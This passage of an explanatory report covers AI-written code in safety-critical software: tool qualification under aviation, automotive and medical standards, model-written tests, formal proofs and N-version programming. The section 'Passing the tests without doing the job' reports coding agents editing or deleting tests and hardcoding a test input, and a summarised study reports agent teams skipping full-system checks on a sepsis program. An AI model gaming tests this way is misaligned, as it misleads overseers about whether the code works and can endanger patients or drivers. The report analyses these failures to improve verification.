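The obvious repair is also incomplete:

```python
oxygen = requests.get(SENSOR_URL, timeout=2).json()["oxygen"]
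```

In Requests, this setting limits the wait for a connection and each pause in the reply, but not the total time. A faulty sensor that sends one character per second could keep the program waiting far longer than two seconds. A separate timer that sounds an alarm after five seconds without a fresh reading would cover both this case and a crash of the main program. The five-second limit would be a derived requirement, and someone with medical knowledge would have to confirm that the patient can safely wait that long.

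MedDeviceGuide explains that after the device is on sale, the manufacturer has to keep watching for new faults and vulnerabilities in each SOUP component. When a component is updated, the manufacturer has to assess the effect on the device and verify again that the component meets its requirements. If a new version of Requests changed how the time limit works, this step should reveal it.

None of these standards treats a library's default behaviour as a hazard. In the oxygen monitor example, the hazard is a patient whose oxygen falls without an alarm, and the indefinite wait is a possible cause. IEC 62304 comes closest to recognising such causes explicitly, because it requires manufacturers to consider failures and unexpected results from SOUP. The assessors' guide to IEC 61508 lists delay among the communication faults that a team must analyse, and time-outs among the defences. This would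 cover the oxygen monitor, but not a default unrelated to communication, such as how a library rounds a number.

The standards do not appear to require a list of every default that a program relies on, but a team can make one. For each library call, the team would record the settings the code leaves out, the values the library uses instead and what happens if those values are wrong. Tools can do part of this. Bandit, a free security scanner for Python, has a rule that reports calls to Requests without a time limit. It would flag the model's original program, but not one with a ten-minute limit.

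## Whether a model that writes code counts as an author or a tool

Safety standards have one set of rules for the people who write code and another for the tools they rely on. A team relies on a tool when, for example, it leaves the search for missing time limits to the code scanner Bandit, because probably nobody else will find one that Bandit misses. A language model fits neither group well. It holds no engineering qualification and cannot take responsibility for a brake controller, but nobody can specify exactly what it should produce for a given request, as they could for a compiler. In practice, how a model is treated depends mostly on how much of its output the team checks.

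### How a conventional code generator earns trust

Machines have written safety-critical code for decades. A control engineer draws a diagram in a modelling language such as Simulink or SCADE, with boxes for calculations and lines that carry numbers between them. The engineer can run the diagram as a simulation, and a code generator translates it into C or another language. MISRA (2025), in its introduction to guidelines on automatic code generation (MISRA AC INT:2025), compares this translation to compiling C into processor instructions.

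Suppose the diagram for a cruise control contains a box that averages the last ten radar distances. The generator turns that box into C code that averages ten readings. The engineer, not the generator, decides to average the distances and how many to include. If the average makes the car brake late, the simulated car brakes late too, and the mistake is in the engineer's diagram. The generator is responsible only for translating the diagram correctly.

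Engineers can check whether generated code behaves like the diagram it came from by running the same test cases through both and comparing the results, a method called back-to-back testing. ISO 26262 lets a team do its unit tests on the diagram, but then requires back-to-back testing.

Trust in code generators has limits, partly because some modelling languages are defined much less precisely than others. MISRA therefore publishes guidelines for Simulink to help engineers avoid ambiguous constructs, much as MISRA C does for C. A generator can also produce code with undefined behaviour because of the diagram, the user's settings or a fault in the generator.

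A language model given the request "smooth the radar distance and brake when the gap gets too small" has to choose how to smooth the distance. It could average ten readings, or five, or use a weighted average, and all of these fit the request. The control engineer made this design decision in the diagram, but here the tool makes it, and there is no simulation to compare the code with.

A language model differs from a conventional code generator mainly because nobody has defined which code is correct for a given request. People often cite the model's randomness as the reason, but it matters less. A team could fix the model's settings so that the same request always produced the same code, though a slight rewording might still change it. Repeatable code can also be wrong, since a conventional generator with a bug makes the same error every time.

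The difference shrinks as requests become more exact. The coding assistant that Zinovyeva and colleagues built for AUMOVIO gives the model each function's opening line and the full text of its requirements, fetched from the company's requirements database. It adds a diagram of the intended behaviour if the function's documentation refers to one. In one example, the requirement gives the permitted engine speed as 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute, so the model does not have to invent those numbers. A team could go further and ask a model only to translate an executable diagram. Back-to-back tests would then work, but conventional generators can already translate such diagrams.

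### When aircraft software needs a qualified tool

Under DO-178C, a tool needs no qualification if the team verifies its output. If the team doesn't verify the output and uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the standard requires, it must qualify the tool. A companion document, DO-330, sets objectives for how the tool's makers specify, develop and verify it, and for what its users must do.

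The work needed to qualify a tool depends on what the tool could get wrong and on the level of the software. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, summarises the three criteria and five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: The output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
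| 2: The tool could miss an error, and the team also cuts back other processes because of its results | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: The tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an assistant writes the code that disengages a level A landing function when the altimeter stops responding. If engineers review, trace and test this code and measure its coverage as they would for any level A code, the assistant needs no qualification. If they want to skip some of that work because the assistant is usually right, the assistant falls under criterion 1 and must be qualified to TQL-1. Qualification at that level is nearly as rigorous as the work required for level A software.

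Tools that check code are far easier to qualify than tools that write it. An analysis tool typically needs only TQL-5, even at level A, and many vendors sell kits containing the tool developer's share of the evidence. It therefore makes sense to leave the model unqualified and qualify the tools that check its code.

A second language model that reviews the code is a checking tool too. If it takes over the code review and nobody verifies its findings, it falls under criterion 3. If the team also runs fewer tests because the review found nothing, criterion 2 applies, and the requirement at level A rises to TQL-4. A team therefore cannot call code fully checked just because another unqualified model approved it.

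### Cars and industrial systems

Clause 11 of ISO 26262 part 8 requires a team to rate each tool on tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is the level of confidence that the team's process would prevent or catch such an error. It is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 for anything less.

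The answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is misleading, because tools at the highest level, TCL3, need the most evidence that they can be trusted. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other two levels, the team can use the tool's record in earlier projects, an evaluation of how its makers developed it, validation tests, or proof that its makers followed a safety standard. For ASIL D, ISO most strongly recommends validation tests and development under a safety standard.

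An assistant that writes code for a brake controller is always TI2. If the team can show that its checks would very probably catch the assistant's errors, the assistant is rated TD1 and TCL1. If the code goes into the car without such checks, it is rated TD3 and TCL3. Two companies could therefore correctly assign different TCLs to the same assistant.

To claim TD1, a team needs evidence that its checks find the kinds of mistake the assistant makes. Working hard on the checks is not enough, because the cruise control's ten-reading average could still pass them all.

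IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes by what their output is for:

- **T1:** nothing the tool produces can contribute to the executable program. A text editor is the usual example.
- **T2:** the tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss a fault but cannot create one.
- **T3:** the output can contribute directly or indirectly to the executable program, as a compiler's does.

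An assistant that writes controller code is T3 whether or not anyone checks the code. Unlike a text editor, which also outputs source code but only stores what the engineer typed, the assistant generates the content.

For a T3 tool, the team needs evidence, based on successful past use and validation, that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without this evidence, the team needs effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults cause in the final system. A language model has no specification of correct output, so a team using one would normally depend on those measures. An assessor would have to decide whether full verification of the code is enough, or whether the system also needs a safeguard such as an independent monitor on the brakes.

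The table shows the same assistant under all three standards.

| Standard | Team fully checks the code | Team doesn't fully check it |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, level A | No qualification | Criterion 1, TQL-1 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 and no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 and the strictest qualification |
| IEC 61508 | T3, with verification as part of the case for controlling the tool's faults | T3, with neither evidence of conformity nor, probably, adequate control measures |

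### Why nobody is likely to qualify the model itself

MISRA's (2020) guidance on claiming compliance with its rules describes how a team can gain confidence in a compiler or analysis tool. The supplier should record the faults users report, warn other users and correct the faults in later releases. The number of users and the faults of the past six to twelve months suggest how stable the tool is. A team can also test whether an analysis tool finds every violation in a set of small files that each break one rule.

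There is no comparable set of files for a model that writes code, because users can ask it for anything. A team could still sample its work. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, applied to functions instead of hours, the team would need about 3,000 functions without a mistake to be 95% confident that the model gets fewer than one in a thousand wrong. The tasks would have to be like those in the real project, and someone would have to judge all 3,000 functions correctly. Even with an error rate of one in a thousand, a program with 2,000 functions would contain two wrong ones on average.

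A validation result would apply to one version of the model. MISRA requires a team to validate a compiler with the same options and library versions that it uses for the product. For a language model, the equivalent would include the model's version, its settings, the standing instructions and probably the project files it can read. A manufacturer can keep all of these fixed if it hosts its own copy of the model, but if it uses the model over the internet, it depends on the provider to keep the old version running.

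TQL-1 would be even harder to achieve, since DO-330 expects the tool's developers to show how its design and code implement its requirements. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote individually. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes such numbers, in neural networks inside aircraft, as often inscrutable to human reviewers. The difficulty is the same for a neural network that writes code.

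### The argument that nothing new is needed

Because qualification is so impractical, the obvious course is to treat the model's code as if a person had written it. Many people go further and conclude that the standards already cover the matter. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The standards judge the code and the evidence for it, not who or what wrote it.
2. Code from an unqualified tool gets the same verification as handwritten code.
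3. That verification is good enough for handwritten code.
4. It is therefore good enough for code from a language model, and the standards need nothing new.

The rules on tools show that the second premise is sound, at least for aircraft and cars. It is also common sense, because manufacturers have always employed some programmers who make more mistakes than others, and verification has to catch those mistakes whoever made them.

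However, the conclusion follows from the third premise only if the usual checks catch models' mistakes as reliably as people's. If models make different mistakes, or produce far more code for each reviewer to check, the same checks may let more faults through.

The first premise is only partly true, because the standards set requirements for the code and also for the people who produce it, the reasons for their decisions and the tools they use.

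#### Competent staff

MISRA requires suppliers to keep records of staff competence so that customers can confirm that the people responsible for applying its rules have the right skills and experience. These people need to understand both the rules and the language, because the rules depend on each other. For example, rule A may protect a program only if everyone follows rule B, so a programmer who gets permission to break rule B may unknowingly make rule A ineffective. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also require competent staff.

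A model might well pass an examination on MISRA C. Passing would help in choosing a model, but it would not satisfy a requirement about staff. The FAA advises treating AI as an algorithm or computer, not a human, because describing it as a colleague makes it unclear who is responsible. According to the FAA, AI can perform the functions of an autopilot but can't be a copilot, and it is not accountable for anything.

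The person who accepts the code therefore has to supply the competence. That person needs to know as much about C and brakes as an author would, and to notice what is missing from code that looks finished. A company that replaces experienced programmers with beginners because the model writes the code would weaken its review of that code, the step it now depends on most.

#### Recorded reasons

A team that breaks a required MISRA rule has to record why. MISRA includes a sample record, in which the software multiplies two 16-bit numbers and stores the 32-bit result:

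```c
prod = (uint32_t)qty * (uint32_t)time_step;   /* follows Rule 10.6 */
prod = qty * time_step;                       /* breaks Rule 10.6 */
```

In the sample, a timing analysis had shown that the first version took far longer than its time budget. The engineers found that their compiler was using a slow multiplication routine, and experiments suggested that the second version would make the compiler use a single fast instruction instead. A team leader signed the record, and an engineering director approved it four weeks later.

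A language model could write a timing record like this in seconds without measuring anything, but the record is useful only because someone took the measurements. An agent can also run a timing tool. If it does, the team should keep the results and the exact program the agent measured, so that an engineer can repeat the test.

The sample also shows how hard it is to check a technical reason. It describes the two versions as equivalent under the C standard, but this is true only for small numbers. If `qty` and `time_step` are both 50,000, their product is 2.5 billion. The compiler in the sample does the second multiplication with signed 32-bit numbers, which have a maximum of 2,147,483,647, so the result is undefined. In a real project the values might never get that large, and most compilers would probably give the right answer anyway. Still, experts wrote and reviewed this text as an example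 for others. A good model might have spotted the error, but a tired reviewer might also miss it in a model's fluent explanation.

A valid reason for a decision doesn't have to describe how the author reached it. A 0.2-second limit on the age of radar readings is justified if it leaves the driver enough time to brake, regardless of who or what proposed the number. A team can therefore meet the requirement for recorded reasons if an engineer works out why the limit is safe and checks the figures. Asking the model afterwards for the reason for 0.2 is not enough.

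#### Repeatable tools

For fully checked code, it hardly matters that a model may write different code tomorrow, though people sometimes raise this as an objection. The team approves and stores the function itself, not the ability to produce it again, and a programmer couldn't write the same function twice from memory either.

The distinction between author and tool matters if the team treats its requests to the model as the source and the code as something it can regenerate. Teams work this way with conventional code generators, where they can change one box in a diagram, run the generator again and get the same code everywhere else. A language model might rewrite forty functions when only one requirement has changed, and every rewritten function would need a new review and new tests. So the team should keep the approved code and have the model edit only what has to change.

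These requirements don't rule out model-written code, but they make the advice to "treat it as handwritten" incomplete. A human author brings training, knowledge of the project and reasons for each decision. When a model writes the code, the manufacturer has to make someone with that training and knowledge responsible for justifying those decisions.

### What MISRA and the authorities have published

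The definition in MISRA's introduction to automatic code generation covers only tools that translate a diagram from a modelling language. The introduction does not mention AI, but its definition excludes a language model that works from a written request.

The distinction between author and tool matters because MISRA relaxes some rules for automatically generated C. In Flaherty's report *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of the tool supplier Perforce explains that the relaxations are for code that no human reads or modifies. For example, the rule against names that differ only by a letter O in place of a zero serves no purpose if nobody reads the names. A team that uses a language model can't benefit from the relaxations, because either engineers review the code and confusing names could mislead them, or nobody reads it and the team is relying on an unqualified tool.

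Rozenau (2025), *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, reports that MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as human-written code, and that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory for it. Rozenau writes for Parasoft, which sells MISRA compliance checkers, so this is a supplier's account and not MISRA's own wording. But Parasoft's *MISRA C 2025* identifies Rozenau as a contributor to the 2025 edition and lists a clarification about AI-generated code among its changes. Banks (2025), *MISRA*, a set of slides by the chair of the MISRA C working group, mentions a separate plan to relax the rules for automatically generated code, but doesn't mention code from language models.

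The FAA comes close to the "same as handwritten" position. It acknowledges that its existing rules and guidance were not written with AI in mind, but considers them general enough to apply. Companies are responsible for their products and for showing compliance, however they created the evidence. This responsibility covers AI-written test reports and traceability links as well as code.

The FAA also thinks that language models trained on the industry's standards may eventually help with software development, testing and traceability more dependably than people working by hand, and it rates research on this as a high priority. But it warns that the models may produce made-up material or fail to meet some criteria. These views come from a research plan, which does not relax any current requirement. EASA's current guidance on DO-178C dates from 2017, before coding assistants of this kind existed,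 and relies on DO-330 for tools.

NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, include a rule on automatically generated source code. NASA wrote it with conventional generators in mind, but it seems to fit language models too. Projects must verify generated code to the same standards as handwritten code. They must also verify the generator, define the limits of its use, control the versions of its inputs and outputs, and have a procedure for changing the code by hand.

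IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers of class C software to plan which development methods and tools they will use. Manufacturers of class B and C software must control the versions of tools that could affect the product, which clearly include coding assistants. Unlike the standards for cars and aircraft, IEC 62304 does not sort tools into classes. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI from January 2025 concerns devices that contain a model. No medical regulator seems to have issued specific rules for AI that writes a device's ordinary code.

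### What companies propose

Specialists disagree widely on this question, as two proposals show. Engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA want models to review work before the models create any. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe a tool that looks for wrong, incomplete or inconsistent software requirements in DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for cars. They estimate that thousands of documents and other items produce tens of millions of pairs to compare, which would take people tens of thousands of working days.

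The tool cannot edit anything. The engineers tuned it to raise too many alarms rather than too few, because a false alarm only adds a review, while a missed error may stay in the product. They expect it to be classified as TI2 and TD1, and therefore TCL1, provided nobody uses its approval as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. Models would write safety-related material only after they had become consistently reliable at review, and with fixed checks on their output.

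This is a cautious plan, but the TD1 rating partly depends on people continuing to look for what the tool misses. Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency among the risks. If engineers come to rely on the tool and read the requirements less carefully, the confidence behind TD1 declines even though the tool hasn't changed.

Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes that AI tools design the software, write the code and tests, and take part in the reviews. The team would classify every AI tool under ISO 26262 and check the results with traditional measures such as static analysis and code coverage, so that very little human intervention would be needed. Slotosch describes the concept as primarily theoretical and says there is no practical experience with it. Slotosch co-founded Validas, whose *Tool Qualification for High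 Risk AI Applications* offers help with qualifying AI tools, so the company would gain if manufacturers adopted the idea.

Slotosch's proposal would need stronger evidence than static analysis and code coverage to justify TD1 for a brake controller. Neither check can show that the car brakes in time when another vehicle cuts in, so the ten-reading average could pass the toolchain's checks without a person considering it.

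The systems that companies have described are closer to NVIDIA's approach. AUMOVIO's assistant lets engineers run the check for rule violations themselves, on any code, because Zinovyeva and colleagues consider models unreliable at judging whether their own code needs scrutiny. In the two-week trial, the developers reported using this check more than the functions that write or edit code. Woven by Toyota's *Agentic AI for a Zero Accident Future* describes MISRA Copilot, which suggests repairs for rule violations but never changes code automatically. An engineer decides whether to accept each suggestion and remains accountable for it.

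ISO 26262's two values for tool impact do not separate uses of language models well. An assistant that suggests a one-line repair and an agent that writes a whole controller are both TI2. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses by how independently the model works, how much its output affects the product and how easily people can inspect the result. This is probably a better guide to how much checking a team needs to do. The paper also warns against both relying on the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason. A model that finds a real contradiction between two brake requirements improves safety, even if nobody would trust it to write the brake software.

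### AI in the product is a separate matter

Much of the regulation with "AI" in its title concerns models that run in the finished product, rather than coding assistants. An example is a neural network that recognises pedestrians for a car, where a mistake by the network can cause an accident directly. When a model writes ordinary C code for the brakes, only the code goes into the car, and engineers can read, trace and test it.

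Most of the FAA's roadmap is about AI that runs on board aircraft. The FAA thought that agreed methods for networks that stay fixed after training might be possible in highly critical systems within three to five years, and expected systems that keep learning in service to take longer. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* also concerns AI in regulated vehicle safety systems. A manufacturer does not have to wait for either effort before using C code written by a model.

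ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, covers AI that performs a safety function, ordinary safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. A coding assistant belongs in its category for AI that engineers use only during development, as an offline support tool. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, and it mostly discusses models that run in the product. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements, again mainly for AI in safety functions.

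The coming editions of the general standards could affect coding assistants without naming them. The third edition of IEC 61508, for example, has new requirements for development tools. The part of ISO 26262 that contains clause 11 went to ballot in October 2026, and a change to how that clause defines tool impact or error detection would apply to language models as well as compilers. Until the new edition is published, a car manufacturer has to justify TD1 for its coding assistant under the 2018 version of the clause.

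## Tests, reviews and proofs that can count as independent evidence

A car manufacturer that rates its coding assistant TD1 claims that its checks would very probably catch the assistant's mistakes. The claim is wrong if the checks contain the same mistakes. For example, if a model misunderstands a braking requirement and then writes both the code and the tests, the tests will probably pass whether or not the car brakes when it should.

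Safety standards require independence, meaning that whoever makes an item is separate from whoever or whatever checks it, so that one mistake does not get past both. Under DO-178C, someone other than the developer must do the check, or a tool can do an equivalent one. More of the standard's objectives require independence at level A than at the lower levels. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also set different degrees of independence for safety assessments. Depending on the integrity level, the assessor may have to be a different person, belong to a different department or, under IEC 61508, come from a different organisation.

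A reviewer who has not worked on the code reads the requirement afresh, and one with a different manager has less reason to overlook a problem when a deadline is close. But organisational distance means little for a language model. The same model may misread a requirement in the same way in two separate conversations, because its training is the same in both. The standards do not seem to address whether one conversation could count as an independent check on the other. A safety team therefore has to look at what the author and the checker have in common, such as the wording of the requirement, the training data or the code itself.

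### Full coverage of a misread requirement

Suppose a cruise control has the requirement "If the radar is working and the gap is too small or the closing speed is too high, the software shall brake." The engineers meant that the car should never brake on readings from a failed radar. But the sentence can also mean that a high closing speed is enough by itself, and a model that reads it this way might write:

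```c
if ((radar_ok && gap_small) || closing_fast) {
    start_braking();
}
```

If the radar fails just after reporting a high closing speed, `closing_fast` may stay true. The car would then brake for no reason, possibly with a lorry close behind.

Here are five possible tests, with the result that each reading of the requirement calls for.

| Test | Radar working | Gap too small | Closing too fast | What the engineers meant | What the model wrote |
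|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | don't brake | don't brake |
| 3 | yes | no | no | don't brake | don't brake |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake | brake |
| 5 | no | no | yes | don't brake | brake |

Test 1 alone gives full statement coverage, because it runs every line. Adding test 3 gives full branch coverage, because the decision has then been both true and false. MC/DC also requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes tests 1 to 4. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the radar is working, tests 1 and 3 only in the gap, and tests 3 and 4 only in the closing speed, and the outcome changes within each pair. MC/DC needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so it takes four here, while trying every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, MC/DC would need at least 11 tests, and trying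 every combination would take 1,024.

The faulty code passes tests 1 to 4, as would correct code, so a team could meet DO-178C's strictest coverage requirement without detecting the mistake. Test 5 can reveal it, but only if the test's author knows the correct result. An engineer who understands the requirement will specify no braking as the expected result, so the faulty code will fail. If a model writes the test from the same misreading of the requirement, it will specify braking, and the faulty code will pass.

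Testers call the source of the expected results an oracle. A coverage tool cannot tell whether the oracle is right.

### Tests that models write

Wrong expected results seem to be the main weakness of model-written tests. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had five models write programs and tests for four sets of programming tasks. They set aside the faults that almost any test would reveal and kept the hardest of the rest for each task, which left 6,066 faulty programs. Tests chosen for branch coverage triggered 38.9% of these faults, meaning the faulty program gave a different output from a correct one. But they detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults, because the tests' expected results were usually wrong too.

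Tests chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults. Tests chosen by mutation testing, which judges tests by how many deliberately planted faults they expose, triggered 32.2%. When the researchers hid the code and asked the models to work out the expected results from the task description, detection rose by only about 6.6% on average. These faults were hard by design, so a team should not expect its own tests to miss 98% of all faults.

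Hamidi and colleagues also report that planted faults, which earlier research had found a reasonable stand-in for human mistakes, were a poor stand-in for the models' mistakes. This weakens the argument that the usual checks are good enough for AI-written code because they are good enough for handwritten code.

Models write better tests when they have not seen the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared two ways of writing tests with five models. When a model wrote a faulty program and then wrote tests for it in the same conversation, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When the same model wrote the tests in a new conversation from the task description alone, they caught 25%. Average line coverage was above 95% for every model in both cases, so it did not reflect this difference.

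When a model was given the code, adding the task description barely improved its tests, so it seems to have relied on the code. Asking the model to reason step by step or to question its own tests did not solve the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when asked to question them, but they caught fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone.

A likely explanation, given in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), is that a model takes the faulty behaviour as intended and writes a test that requires it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that when models write tests from faulty code, coverage is only weakly related to how well the tests find bugs.

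Even the better of the two methods missed three-quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues used short Python tasks and mostly small models, so the exact figures may not apply to a brake controller or to the strongest models of late 2026. But the difference between the methods appeared with all five models, and starting a new conversation takes almost no effort.

Model-written tests can also find faults that people have missed. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model that could look up relevant parts of each project wrote tests that caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' own human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison is uneven because the human-written tests were general and had presumably already missed most of these bugs. The result still supports using a model as an additional tester of code that people wrote.

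### Passing the tests without doing the job

A coding agent that can see the tests may find a way to pass them without solving the task. Developers have seen agents edit a test, delete it or write code that works only for the test's exact input. Suppose the only test of a landing function says that an altimeter reading 250 milliseconds old must count as lost. This function passes:

```c
bool altimeter_lost(uint32_t age_ms)
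{
    return age_ms == 250u;
}
```

It also has full coverage, but in flight it would treat a reading 251 milliseconds old as good. Training that rewards passing tests also rewards such code, so an agent can produce it without anything like an intention to cheat.

A reviewer would notice the problem in a one-line function, but perhaps not in a ten-thousand-line program. Keeping some tests where the agent can neither read nor change them is safer. Hidden tests still need correct expected results, so they solve only part of the problem.

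### People reading generated code

There seems to be little direct evidence on how well people find faults in AI-written code, and none for safety-critical software. People found far more weaknesses in GitHub Copilot's programs than a scanner did, but they presumably knew what to look for, whereas a reviewer of a brake controller has to notice a problem that nobody has described.

The amount of code also makes review difficult. One of Jahan and colleagues' interviewees generated 65,000 lines in five days. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 325 hours, or about eight working weeks, so a reviewer who has two weeks would have to skim most of them.

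Some programmers have decided to read less of the code that AI writes for them. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) discusses Robert C. Martin, a well-known author on programming, who wrote in July 2026 that he did not read his agents' code and relied instead on many kinds of tests and quality checks. Martin has since partly retreated from this approach. Seemann argues that reading code was never foolproof and that an automated process only has to be better than people, but does not claim that any process is better yet.

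This is a fair objection to treating human review as a gold standard. But if agents write all the tests and quality checks, even a large number of checks can provide little independent evidence. Seemann also points out that if a fault injures someone, a court can sentence the person who approved the release but not the model.

Reviewers can make their judgement more independent by deciding what the code should do before they read it. For the braking decision, an engineer could in a few minutes write down the right answer for all eight combinations of the three conditions. Comparing these answers with the code would expose the misreading, even though the code looks sensible on its own.

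### Agents checking agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) found that having other agents review code when people cannot read all of it does not reliably make the result safer. The study compared single agents with teams in which every agent used the same Claude model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. In each team, a project manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave each part to a different coding agent.

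With three of the five models, the teams' programs caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With the other two models, which were less capable, it was only one to five points. On another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how safely a team of its agents will work.

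Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data and less likely to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the connection was weaker for the news recommender.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by dedicated reviewers, by other coding agents and by the project manager, with and without instructions about safety. None worked reliably. Making one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, helped more. Results were best when the project manager also wrote a document about the system's safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task it came close, except with Opus 4.6.

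The study covered only Claude models and measured how agents balance safety against cost, not how many coding mistakes they overlook. But human teams can fail in the same way when everyone checks their own part and nobody runs the complete system. An agent that checks only whether the code for the ten-reading average computes an average will find nothing wrong with it.

Being responsible for safety also did not make the safety lead independent. It could edit the program, which made it one of the authors, so at the higher DO-178C levels someone or something else would have to verify its changes.

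### How FORGE combines a model with provers

A formal proof can cover every possible input at once, while tests only sample them. Proofs usually require skills that few programmers have, so Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that generates the mathematics from ordinary Java code. They published it in June 2026. FORGE works in seven steps:

1. Engineers write numbered requirements and a description of the system.
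2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program in a restricted form of Java, starting with the overall structure and then filling in the details. Automatic checks establish that the program compiles, follows the restrictions and has some code for every requirement.
3. A parser turns the Java code into a structured model of the program.
4. Another tool extracts a state machine, which lists the system's modes and the events and conditions that move it from one mode to another.
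5. FORGE generates three mathematical descriptions, one from the model of the Java code and two from the state machine.
6. A different verifier checks each description. Dafny checks each change of mode against a contract that states what must hold before and after it. FDR4 searches for states in which the system gets stuck or loops for ever without responding. Isabelle proves that every mode has a way to continue and that certain properties always hold. A final audit rejects empty proofs, such as a proof that "true" is true.
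7. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the model, which corrects the program, and the process repeats.

Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on the controllers of a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. The programs were 221 to 618 lines long. In all 15 runs, five for each controller, the program passed every check after two or three rounds.

None of 30 programs written in a single attempt, without feedback, passed every check, partly because of mistakes that are unlikely to hurt anyone. All ten programs for the gas robot failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. In a more informative experiment, the model received feedback from the compiler and the other early checks but did not see the verifiers' results. All 15 programs still failed at least one verifier.

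The verifiers also caught different problems. In one version of the gas robot's program, the final mode contained no code. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, but Isabelle could not prove that the mode had a way to continue, and the model added a step in which the robot waits. The empty mode was harmless in the Java program, so a failed proof does not always indicate a danger.

### What a proof leaves open

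A proof shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification can be wrong. Suppose the engineers write the misread braking rule as a formal specification. A verifier could then correctly prove that the code follows the rule for all eight combinations of conditions, including the four in which the radar is not working, and the car would still brake for no reason.

In FORGE, much of what the verifiers prove comes from the Java program itself. If a requirement gives a safe distance of 15 metres and the AI writes 1.5 in the program, the model extracted from the program will also contain 1.5. The proofs could all succeed, and the requirements check would still find code for that requirement. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this check finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones.

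Wei and colleagues also have not proved that the extracted models mean the same as the Java code, and nobody has qualified the extraction tools. Even if the extraction were perfect, the results would still depend on assumptions about the compiler, processor and sensors. They therefore offer the results as evidence for a safety engineer to examine, and do not claim the evidence is enough for certification.

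Still, proof leaves less for a person to check. A page of specification may be easier to review than thousands of lines of code, and checking the code against it with a verifier avoids errors caused by human fatigue. But someone has to check the specification. FORGE's developers count it as an advantage that programmers never have to read the formal models, yet for a brake controller, an engineer who did not write the code should compare the proved statements with the requirements.

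### Separate programs that fail together

Engineers have also tried to gain independence by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This is N-version programming. It works very well if the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 demands, they would then fail together once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 demands.

Now suppose that 5% of each version's failures come from a mistake that both versions contain. The shared mistake alone makes both fail in

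0.05 × 1/1,000 = 50 of every million demands,

which is about 50 times as often. Better programs do not remove the problem. If each version fails only once in 10,000 demands and 5% of the failures are still shared, the versions fail together about 500 times as often as independence would predict.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

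Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

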